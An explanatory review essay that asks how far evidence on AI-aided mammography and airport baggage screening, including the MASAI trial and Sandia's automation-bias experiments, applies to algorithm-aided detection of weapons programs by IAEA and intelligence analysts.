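# Applying Evidence from Mammography and Baggage Screening to Algorithm-Aided Detection of Weapons Programs

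## The three kinds of search being compared

Algorithm-aided detection of weapons programs uses software to pick out items from satellite images, surveillance footage, trade records and publications that may point to secret work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An indicator is a sign that makes an item interesting, such as a building of a certain type, an odd purchase or a series of papers on a sensitive subject. People who work for national intelligence services or on nuclear safeguards then decide what the indicators mean. Safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use.

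Researchers have published very little on how well these people and their software perform together, but a great deal on two other groups who look for something rare among many harmless items: radiologists who read mammograms for breast cancer, and security officers who read X-ray images of luggage. In all three settings, an algorithm (the aid) puts a mark (a flag) on whatever looks suspicious, and a human makes the decision. How much of the evidence from mammography and baggage screening applies to weapons analysts depends on how similar the tasks are, which is easiest to judge by comparing an example of each.

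### A mammogram, a bag and a satellite image

*ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, reproduces the mammogram of a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer of the milk ducts, with the tumour outlined and the computer's suspicion score attached. Her doctors called her back for further tests. In Germany two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbiter may have to settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. Readers without AI found between 5.1 and 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens in the Danish, Swedish and German figures compiled in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

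If radiologists recall a woman after screening, a pathologist can examine a tissue sample to determine whether she has cancer. If they pass her as healthy, later follow-up can show whether they missed one. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, for instance, established who had cancer from tissue analysis, 24 months of follow-up, or both. A false alarm causes anxiety and may lead to a needle biopsy. A miss delays diagnosis, and the cancer found later is often worse.

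At an airport checkpoint, an officer has a few seconds to examine each X-ray image. The machine draws a box around material whose density resembles that of an explosive, and newer software does the same for the shapes of guns and knives. Most officers will never see a real bomb in their careers. Guns and knives turn up more often, usually because the owner forgot about them, but still in a tiny fraction of bags. When an officer stops a bag, a colleague opens it and finds out within minutes whether it contains a threat. Nobody opens the bags that pass, so a missed knife generally leaves no record. Airports partly fill this gap with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, so that a supervisor can count the misses and the officer learns of each one at once. A false alarm means a few minutes' delay and a repacked suitcase, while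 a miss usually does no harm but very occasionally leads to the loss of an aircraft.

An imagery analyst compares a satellite image of an industrial site with an older one, and software may already have marked what has moved or grown in between. Iran was an example in October 2025, four months after the United States had bombed several of its nuclear sites. Associated Press' *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025) reports that the IAEA had detected renewed movement there, although its inspectors lacked full access. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, saw nothing to suggest substantive work. "These are big industrial sites where there is movement," he said in Iran International's *No signs of suspicious work at bombed Iranian sites, IAEA chief says* (2025). An aid that flagged the movement would have been correct but would have given the analyst no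 information about a weapon.

Nobody knows how common secret weapons programs are, because the states that have them hide them. The truth sometimes emerges when inspectors get in and take samples, sometimes decades later, and in some cases perhaps never. Errors can also do far more harm than in the other two kinds of search. A missed program can end in a nuclear bomb, and a false alarm can lead to sanctions or strengthen a case for war. An inspection agency, unlike a radiologist, can be accused of helping to start a war. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear obligations, and the 12-day war followed within days. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, then had to defend it against the charge that it had supplied the justification. In UNIFEED's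 *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025), he tells an Iranian journalist that he "vigorously" rejects the idea that a report led to a war.

### The terms in small numbers

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have breast cancer. The prevalence, meaning the share of examined items that contain a target, is 1%. The radiologist calls back 8 of the 10, so her sensitivity, the share of targets she detects, is 80%. She correctly passes 975 of the 990 women without cancer, so her specificity, the share of target-free items she correctly passes, is about 98.5%. The other 15 women come back for tests they did not need. Her false alarms outnumber the cancers she finds, 15 to 8, despite her very good specificity, because far more women are healthy than have cancer.

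In weapons work, prevalence is easy to confuse with the base rate, which is the share of states or sites that have a weapons program, whether or not anybody knows it. Suppose 2 of 100 states hide a program. Analysts suspect one of the two, so they order 200 images of its sites and 300 of all the other states' sites, and 20 of the 500 images show something that belongs to a program. Prevalence among the images is 20 in 500, or 4%, while the base rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. If the analysts order more images of the state they suspect, the prevalence rises but the base rate does not change. Population screening hardly has this problem, since the screening programme invites everyone of a given age and each woman contributes one examination per round.

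The last term is the decision criterion, which is how much evidence a person or an algorithm requires before saying that a target is present. Suppose two officers screen the same 100 bags, 5 of which contain a knife. The first stops a bag if he has the slightest doubt. He stops 20 and finds all 5 knives, a sensitivity of 100%, but he also stops 15 of the 95 harmless bags. The second stops a bag only when she is nearly certain. She stops 4 and finds 3 knives, a sensitivity of 60%, with only 1 harmless bag stopped. The two may be equally good at telling knives from harmless items and differ only in their criterion, so sensitivity reported without specificity is a poor measure of skill. Someone at the manufacturer or the airport chose the aid's criterion. People may shift theirs without noticing, as in the prevalence effect, where they miss a larger share of targets once targets become rare.

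### The MASAI trial

The best single piece of evidence on aided search for rare targets is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial within Sweden's ordinary national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to each of two ways of reading mammograms, and the analysis excluded only 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes.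 The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists to look at. About nine in ten examinations went to a single reader, and the reading work fell by 44%.

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one). A screening programme learns of its false alarms quickly because it follows up with every woman it calls back, but it learns of its misses only if somebody keeps track of the women it sent home. A trial that counted only the cancers found at screening would leave out the misses, so an aid could seem effective by finding many slow, harmless growths while missing the dangerous ones. Interval cancers also matter most to patients because they tend to be more aggressive, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer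 screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes their rate as a key quality indicator for screening programmes.

Not all interval cancers are due to human error, though. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. Some grew so fast that they did not exist on the day of screening, and others were present but invisible on a mammogram, so no reader could have caught them. Random assignment spreads both kinds evenly across the groups, apart from chance, so a difference between the groups reflects the way of reading.

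By December 2025 every participant had completed two years of follow-up, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains. There had been 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women. The trial tested for non-inferiority, which meant the investigators had decided in advance to accept the new method if the data excluded a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that standard. The data do not establish a fall in interval cancers, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

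Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p=0.031). The difference held across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from a looser criterion that flagged more healthy women. The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous, with 75 invasive against 89 and 38 large against 48, though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

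*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), which describes the trial's three analyses, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. With interval cancers included, the AI group had 7.95 known cancers per 1,000, which gives screening a sensitivity of 80.5%. The control group had 6.76, which gives a sensitivity of about 74%. Sensitivity could not be calculated without the follow-up that identified the interval cancers.

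By the same sum, the AI group ended with roughly 1.2 more cancers per 1,000, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. This gap is the trial's weakest point. Chance may account for part of it. Some of the extra cancers will be tumours that the AI caught early and that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years, which is the purpose of screening. Others may be growths that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The European panel leans towards a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems more likely, but it is an inference from the type of tumour.

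The aid itself also has limits. In a retrospective study, the software version that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 45.0% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. A newer version raised the share for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers practically unchanged at 44.5%, so it improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

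Even so, MASAI has what a sceptic would ask for: random assignment, real patients at real prevalence, an independent check on the answer, and a count of missed cancers. No comparable study exists of people who search for weapons programs.

### What the aids do in weapons work

The IAEA is the first place to look because it describes its methods in public. It is interested in software because of its workload. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2017 it acquired 556 images, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

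Software first helps analysts search open sources, such as scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases and social media. The Open-Source Information System, described by Parada and colleagues, continuously crawls the web and collects documents, which analysts then review, tag and annotate for an internal library. Much of the searching still depends on keywords, so it can miss a paper that doesn't use the expected term. The IAEA has therefore built prototypes that rank new documents by predicted relevance, and a classifier that sorts documents by the part of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern. Ranking is a gentler intervention than drawing a box around a tumour, but it may have more drastic effects. A document at the bottom of the list may never be read, whereas in MASAI one radiologist read even the lowest-scored mammograms.

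AI already brings gains in reviewing surveillance footage from cameras inside nuclear facilities, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA's report on a workshop that its safeguards department held with 30 outside experts in January 2025. The report also suggests exploring a more ambitious use, in which models that handle both images and text would detect unexpected movements of nuclear material.

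The third task is the closest to the radiologist's. In change detection, software aligns two satellite images of the same place from different dates and measures how much each pixel or object has changed. Analysts use the result to check whether a facility still matches what the state has declared, or whether new construction or mining has begun. Other sensors detect signs of a plant's operation, such as vapour from cooling towers or warm water entering a river, which analysts can use to estimate how much nuclear material the plant is using or producing.

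Parada and colleagues list four obstacles to training such software. There are few historical examples, whereas a hospital archive holds thousands of confirmed cancers. The images are too sensitive to share, and a state might take a variety of routes. Labelled pictures are also scarce, because only experts can do the labelling and it takes them a long time. The 2025 workshop advised the agency to develop internal benchmarks for how models for satellite imagery perform under safeguards conditions, which suggests that adequate ones did not yet exist. A year later, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), a list of needs for which the agency seeks outside money and expertise, still included better change detection in large volumes of data. It also announces "SGAi", an initiative to identify uses for AI in safeguards and deploy it, and "SGLake", a platform meant to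 combine the department's scattered data.

National intelligence services disclose far less. The best-known aid is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in drone video. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the government, later took over part of it. Public descriptions of Maven mostly concern vehicles, buildings and other military objects. There is even less public information on the search for chemical and biological weapons, which is why any comparison with screening relies so heavily on the nuclear inspectors.

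### A flag on an item and a judgment about a state

According to the IAEA workshop report, AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because the software may not even propose a conclusion. The report's disclaimer attributes its views to the participants, so it is better evidence of the department's thinking than of a binding rule.

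Grossi has taken the same position in person. In 2025 a story circulated that the agency had reached its findings on Iran with the help of Mosaic, a data platform made by the American company Palantir. The fullest account of his reply is Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-generated summary of a United Nations meeting, so its wording needs some caution. According to the summary, he denied that the agency uses Mosaic to monitor Iran or any other country in a way that replaces inspections, and he dismissed the notion of a "mysterious AI platform" that his staff follow blindly. About a week later he told the broadcaster France 24 that "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines", as quoted by Iran International.

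The denial is credible, but it only addresses who draws the conclusion. Grossi also said that AI helps the agency filter and order its information. Filtering can influence a conclusion because the analyst never sees the papers and images it removes. Distinguishing two kinds of decision helps show where this influence enters.

A flag means that an image, document or stretch of footage deserves a second look, while a judgment is a conclusion that a state has a weapons program, that it does not, or that the evidence is insufficient to say. At the IAEA, an analyst first compares a flagged change at a site with what the state has declared. Specialists check open-source material before it goes into the file, which also holds the state's own reports and inspection results. A State evaluation group, a team of IAEA staff that assesses one country as a whole, then draws the conclusion. Intelligence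 services follow a comparable process in all-source analysis, where the file may also contain intercepted communications and reports from human informants.

In mammography the two decisions nearly coincide, because a suspicious spot leads to a biopsy, which settles whether the woman has cancer. A satellite image doesn't lead so directly to a conclusion about a weapons program. One state could have 40 flagged items that all turn out to be fertiliser plants, roads or warehouses, while its neighbour has a single flag and traces of uranium that it cannot explain. Counting flags would direct concern at the wrong country. The Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 followed the agency's statement that Tehran had failed to explain undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The case rested on the material and the missing explanation, evidence that no object detector could have supplied.

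Some evidence from medicine suggests that algorithmic aids help more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez separates bounded detection tasks, in which software marks something in an image, from open-ended diagnosis, in which a doctor assembles scattered information into an explanation. Randomized trials of detection aids are favourable. Besides MASAI, one trial of 685 patients found that an aid raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors spotted a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The review found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023, scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently had access to good answers but did not benefit from them. This is weak evidence, because it comes from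 one trial on written cases with a model that is now several generations old, and a present-day system might change the result. Still, the difference between detection and diagnosis resembles the difference between flagging an image and judging whether a state has a weapons program.

It also affects what researchers could test. They could, at least in principle, run a trial like MASAI on flags by giving analysts thousands of images with known targets hidden among them and assigning the aid at random. A trial of that design isn't feasible for judgments about states, because there are fewer than 200 states and the true answer for most of them is either obvious or unavailable.

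## The view that the findings apply because human search is the same

Some researchers think the screening findings can be applied without waiting for such a trial. They think an analyst scanning a satellite image has the same limited attention as a radiologist or a security officer, and falls into the same habits when software helps her, whatever she is looking for. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that does research for nuclear safeguards, make this argument explicitly in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*. They describe an exercise in which people look for a letter T among shapes that resemble an L. The exercise takes no expertise, but they say it relies on "the same fundamental cognitive processes" as the specialized searches in safeguards.

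This view rests on two patterns in human behaviour. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and people who work with an aid tend to stop looking for what the aid has not marked. Because the claim is about an algorithm's flags, it does not require that judging whether a state has a weapons program resembles reading a mammogram.

### Why people miss rare targets

In most laboratory studies of visual search, half the pictures contain a target. In breast screening in North America, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether this difference matters. Twelve people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs of other objects, with no time limit. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures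 contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At 1% prevalence, each person searched 2,000 pictures, 20 of which contained a tool.

Miss rates are higher for simulated baggage. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reported an example that Jeremy Wolfe gave in a talk, based on his laboratory's experiments. When X-rays of 20 bags containing guns or knives are mixed with X-rays of 20 harmless bags, a typical participant misses about four of the bags with weapons. When the same 20 are put into a pile of 1,000, the participant misses eight or nine. The bags are no harder to read, but the miss rate rises from about 20% to over 40%.

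One early objection was that people see the target but press "absent" out of habit after hundreds of empty pictures. This holds to some extent for simple pictures, where people catch many of these slips if they can correct their last answer. With realistic luggage X-rays, the extra misses remained even when people could correct an answer, so pressing the wrong key cannot be the whole explanation.

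*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the leading explanation, which involves two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a person needs before she calls an item a target. The other is the time she will spend on a picture before she gives up and answers "absent". After a long run of empty pictures, she expects the next one to be empty too, so she wants more evidence before she calls a doubtful shape a knife, and she gives up sooner. She therefore dismisses some knives she looks at and never looks at others.

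A standard pair of formulas separates the ability to tell targets from harmless items from the willingness to report them. Let H be the share of targets a person reports and F the share of harmless items she wrongly reports. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that she is better at telling the two kinds of item apart. A higher c means that she has a stricter criterion. (Psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing, because in medicine that word means H.)

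Suppose an officer detects 80% of the bags that contain weapons and wrongly stops 20% of the harmless ones. Her d′ is 1.68 and her c is 0. Weapons then become rare, and she detects only 57%. If she can still tell the two kinds of bag apart as well as before and only her criterion has changed, her d′ stays at 1.68, her false alarms fall to about 7%, and her c rises to 0.67. If instead she had become tired or careless, she would miss more weapons without that fall in false alarms, and her d′ would drop. Experimenters can therefore distinguish the two cases by counting both kinds of error.

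Experiments on low prevalence have mostly found a change in the criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and one near 50%. Low prevalence made the criterion stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect by the standards of psychology. The change in d′ was 0.13, and its interval included zero. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The type of picture (baggage, medical images, everyday objects or letters) also made no reliable difference, which is what people who hold this view would expect.

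The estimate of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that studies finding little effect went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Participants also shifted their criterion more when told after every picture whether they had been right. Laboratory studies that give this feedback may overstate the effect for people who seldom get it, especially weapons analysts.

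Demanding more evidence for a rare event is often sensible. Suppose a searcher minds a miss as much as a false alarm. When half the pictures contain a target, she should report one whenever a target would be more likely than a harmless item to produce what she sees. When only 1% do, there are 99 empty pictures for each one with a target, so she should report one only when a target would be more than 99 times as likely to produce what she sees. Demanding more evidence because targets are rare does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times worse, the right criterion at 1% would be the one she used at 50%.

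Wolfe doubts that people can make this correction by trying. In the Scientific American interview *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, he said that we have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it, and that telling yourself the search is important does not help. If he is right, an intelligence service cannot rely on its analysts to make the correction just because they know that missing a bomb program would be a disaster.

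### Trained people at their own work

Students in a laboratory may not try as hard as people who search for a living, so Wolfe's group gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-rayed bags and asked them to report guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners detected more of the threats in the fourth set, and that some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. The rarity of threats evidently affects trained officers too. The lasting improvement is harder to interpret, because practice would also have helped by the fifth set.

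The same group tested several possible remedies in the laboratory, including bursts of frequent targets, making people respond more slowly, and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only the bursts, combined with feedback, raised the detection of rare targets. They also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other items.

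The best test with working professionals took place at a hospital in Boston. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, selected 50 mammograms with confirmed cancers and 50 from women who had stayed healthy for at least two years. Over nine months they inserted these 100 cases, under fictitious names, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months after the last case was inserted, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, with a cancer prevalence of 50%.

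In the clinic the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). In the laboratory they missed 12% of the same cancers on average. All six laboratory readers detected seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader detected each of the other eight. So each of the 15 was visible to someone with the same training who expected to find cancer.

Wolfe concludes that about half of the cancers missed in screening may be missed because they are rare. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, radiologists were doing their real job amid whatever else was happening that day, while in the laboratory they knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also explain that a cleaner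 design is impossible, because raising the prevalence in a working clinic to 50% would immediately reveal the experiment, and a laboratory session at 1% would need thousands of healthy cases.

The clinic data fit the criterion explanation less well than the laboratory data do. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, as the explanation predicts, but the drop was not statistically significant. Applying the formulas above to the published rates gives a c of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the criterion was stricter in the clinic. But d′ was also lower there, at 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the laboratory. The gap in d′ could easily be chance, because the clinic data come from single readings of only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases. It could also mean that radiologists are slightly worse at telling cancers from healthy cases on an ordinary working day,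 in which case rarity would explain only part of the difference in misses.

Airport checkpoints and breast clinics both look for several kinds of target, some much rarer than others. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, gives the example of architectural distortion, a sign of possible cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. Studying targets that rare takes an enormous number of searches, which Mitroff and Biggs got from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those 27% of the time. They spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. Players in a game have little at stake. They have also had the least practice at recognizing the items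 they rarely see, so the results don't separate the effect of rarity from that of unfamiliarity, though an analyst would usually face both together too.

If the result holds for analysts, ordering more images of suspicious sites would not fully protect them against missing a rare sign. Many of the images may show ordinary indicators, such as new buildings and fresh earthworks, while the one sign that distinguishes an enrichment plant from a factory appears once in several thousand images. On this view, an analyst's attention to that sign depends on how often she has seen it, and seeing many ordinary indicators helps little.

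### Sandia's experiments with an imperfect aid

None of this work varied an algorithm, though the hospital's radiologists did have an older kind of computer-aided detection. Whether people rely too much on an aid is a separate question, which the Sandia team studied with safeguards in mind. Automation bias is the usual term for relying on an aid so much that people accept its errors or overlook what it leaves out.

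*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with the T-and-L exercise. Each picture showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar, and the other shapes had off-centre crossbars. Participants saw 120 pictures, most of which contained a T, and clicked "present" or "absent" for each without being told whether they were correct. They were online workers paid two dollars each, and the analysis covered about 1,400 of them after the team removed those who had clicked at random or failed attention checks.

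The aid was simulated, which let the team decide when it would be wrong. It drew a blue box around the letter it had supposedly identified as a T, or no box if it found none. It could err by boxing an L in a picture without a T (a false alarm), by leaving a real T unmarked (a miss), or by boxing an L and leaving the T unmarked in the same picture. The team told participants that the aid might not always be accurate.

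In the first experiment, 37 people working without an aid classified 80% of the pictures correctly and found about 74% of the targets. In the second, 208 people worked with aids that were correct on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of pictures. Their accuracy rose steadily with the quality of the aid, from 87% with the worst to 97% with the best. Even the aid that was wrong on half the pictures seemed to help, though part of the gain over the first experiment may come from the participants, since the second used only workers with a record of careful work. The later experiments used ordinary workers again, and most of the aided groups still did better than 80%.

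An average like this doesn't show what happens when the aid is wrong. The third experiment, with 587 people, varied the mix of errors the aid made, and in some groups it made only one kind. The table shows the share of the aid's errors that participants corrected.

| Accuracy of the aid | Second experiment: wrong boxes rejected | Second experiment: unmarked targets found | Third experiment, one kind of error only: wrong boxes rejected | Third experiment, one kind of error only: unmarked targets found |
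|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 78% | 48% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 74% | 43% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 64% | 37% |

People were much better at rejecting a wrong box than at finding an unmarked T, because they only had to look inside the box to reject it but had to search the whole picture to find the T. Participants in the second experiment found fewer than 70% of the unmarked targets, whichever aid they used. The people with no aid had found about 74% of their targets, although they were a less select group. An aid that fails to mark a target can therefore make its user less likely to find it than someone with no aid.

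It is less certain that better aids make people worse at catching errors. Gastelum and colleagues, writing for safeguards specialists, report that participants noticed fewer errors of both kinds as the aid improved. In the fuller account by Matzen and colleagues, the evidence is firmer for wrong boxes. Participants in the second experiment rejected significantly fewer of them with the 95% aid than with the 50% aid, even though checking a box takes only a moment. For unmarked targets, Matzen and colleagues conclude that there was little or no decline, since people did badly throughout. The downward trends in the last two columns of the table are not statistically significant. The clearest decline came in another part of the third experiment, where two thirds of the aid's errors were misses and participants found 46% of the unmarked targets with a 70% aid but 26% with a 90% aid.

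The fourth and fifth experiments, with about 300 people each, tested whether instructions help. A warning to look out for unmarked targets did not help, and people who received it found about 30% of them, whatever the quality of the aid. It worked better to tell participants that the pictures *without* a T were the most important to classify correctly, whether or not the aid was accurate. With the 70% aid, people given this instruction found 51% of the unmarked targets, while those told that all pictures mattered equally found 28%. The first group apparently took the instruction as a reason to search every picture that had no box. A supervisor of imagery analysts might therefore do better to ask them to confirm that the unflagged images are clean than to warn them about the software. But this was one instruction in one experiment, and those who followed it still missed about half of the unmarked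 targets.

People rely on detection aids in this way when searching for cancers as well as letters. In laboratory studies of mammogram reading that Matzen and colleagues review, accurate marks helped people find cancers, but people were very likely to miss a cancer the system failed to mark. Warnings did little there either, and only telling people not to use the marks at all made a clear difference. The agreement between the cancer and letter results is good evidence that the target hardly matters. Sandia's study with a more realistic target, photographs of cooling towers, complicates that view, because a small group of nuclear experts resisted the aid's errors better than online workers did.

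The five experiments do not test rarity, though. A T appeared in 60% of the pictures (two thirds in the third experiment), far more often than targets appear at a checkpoint or in a clinic. Only the aid's errors became rarer as it improved. Matzen and colleagues reasonably compare this to the prevalence effect, but they measured how much people rely on an aid when targets are common. They also acknowledge that their participants had little reason to care. Some results rest on very few pictures. For example, each person using the 90% aid in the second experiment saw only four unmarked targets of the simple kind. All the pictures showed letters on a background. Reading the top of a ranked list of documents is a different task, so applying the findings to an analyst who does it relies on analogy.

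The two effects may well compound in real work. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 images, 100 of which show an indicator, and the aid marks 90 of the 100. The other ten are among more than 9,000 unmarked images, where the prevalence is about 0.1%. The game players spotted only 27% of the items in that range, and the analyst has another reason to search less carefully, because the software found nothing in these images. The calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that she looks at the unmarked images at all.

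### False alarms and the response to them

An aid that misses fewer targets usually marks more harmless items, and people may then take its marks less seriously. Automation researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alarm, from reliance, which is feeling reassured when it is silent. Matzen and colleagues review earlier studies in which misses and false alarms each weakened both compliance and reliance, but false alarms reduced compliance significantly more. Users often don't notice a missed target, but they discover false alarms themselves.

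In one of those studies, participants did a tracking task while an automated system helped them monitor something else. They did worse with a system prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. They watched the raw data themselves when the system tended to miss things, but when it tended to raise false alarms, they had to stop and evaluate each one, which slowed them down, and they also made more errors when the alarm was genuine. Operators of physical security systems have a similar problem when there are too many alarms to check. So do tornado forecasters, since too many false warnings may make the public less willing to take shelter.

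Sandia's third experiment had the opposite result. With the 90% aid, participants rejected 89% of the wrong boxes when two thirds of the aid's errors were false alarms, but only 50% when one third were. They also found 44% of the unmarked targets in the first case and 26% in the second, though that difference could be chance. Seeing the aid make obvious mistakes apparently kept them alert. Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to prefer false alarms to misses, but their reasons are that users are less likely to notice a miss and that limiting misses is so important in safeguards. They still don't want so many false alarms that users begin to ignore the marks.

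The two results are compatible if the effect of false alarms depends on how much time and attention each one takes. Sandia's participants could dismiss a wrong box at a glance, saw at most eight wrong boxes in that comparison, and had nothing else to do. The people in the tracking study had to interrupt another task each time. A safeguards analyst who receives a flag on a new building has to check the building against what the state has declared, and perhaps order another image, while the rest of her queue waits. Her situation is closer to that of the people in the tracking study, even if she searches images the same way everybody else does.

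## The view that the findings do not apply because the work is different

Someone can accept every result about letters, luggage and mammograms and still doubt that they apply to weapons analysts. Much of an analyst's work is not search, and the effects of an aid have sometimes changed when researchers gave people a new kind of target or gave the same task to different people.

### Search and inference

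A screener looks for a known kind of object in one image and usually decides within seconds. She has seen guns from many angles in training, and whether one bag contains a gun does not depend on any other bag. An analyst may spend months on a single question, such as why a chemical company has built a second plant. The reports she receives arrive out of order, contradict each other and mostly have innocent explanations. She also may not know what the target looks like. A state can enrich uranium or make plutonium in a reactor, and the two routes leave different signs. A biological weapons program can use the same fermenters as a vaccine factory, so there may be nothing in any image that would settle the question.

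This difference affects the measures that screening researchers use. To calculate the share of targets that a person reports, an experimenter must know which items are targets, and a picture in an experiment either contains a T or does not. But the status of an invoice for vacuum pumps depends on the buyer. It is an indicator if the buyer is a front company for an enrichment program and a routine purchase if the buyer dries food, and the invoice may look the same in both cases. An analyst who passes over it on Monday has not missed a target in the way a radiologist misses a tumour, because the invoice becomes significant only on Friday, when a colleague finds out who owns the company.

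Suppose a country has 40,000 industrial firms, and each year one in 20 buys high-strength aluminium, one in 20 buys vacuum pumps, and one in 20 buys frequency converters, which control the speed of motors. Each purchase is ordinary, since 2,000 firms buy each product, but if the purchases are unrelated, only about five firms buy all three. The true number would be higher, because some industries need all three products. An aid that scored invoices one at a time would give all of them low scores, and an analyst who checked each score against its invoice would agree. She could find the firms that bought all three only by putting the invoices together. Experiments on how people check boxes around single objects do not measure how well they can do this.

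People also make different errors when they infer than when they search. A searcher tends to give up too early or to demand too much evidence. An analyst who builds a case over months can settle on an explanation and then read each new report as support for it. An aid that ranks documents by their similarity to those she has already found relevant might make this worse by showing her more of the same. The letter and luggage experiments could not have detected this error, because their participants judged each picture separately and had no explanation to defend.

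The closest experiment with documents comes from Sandia. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* examines people whose job is to decide whether a document contains classified information. Automated suggestions could improve their decisions when accurate and impair them when inaccurate, which broadly matches the findings for images. But these reviewers apply rules to one document at a time, so their work requires fairly little inference despite the large amount of reading.

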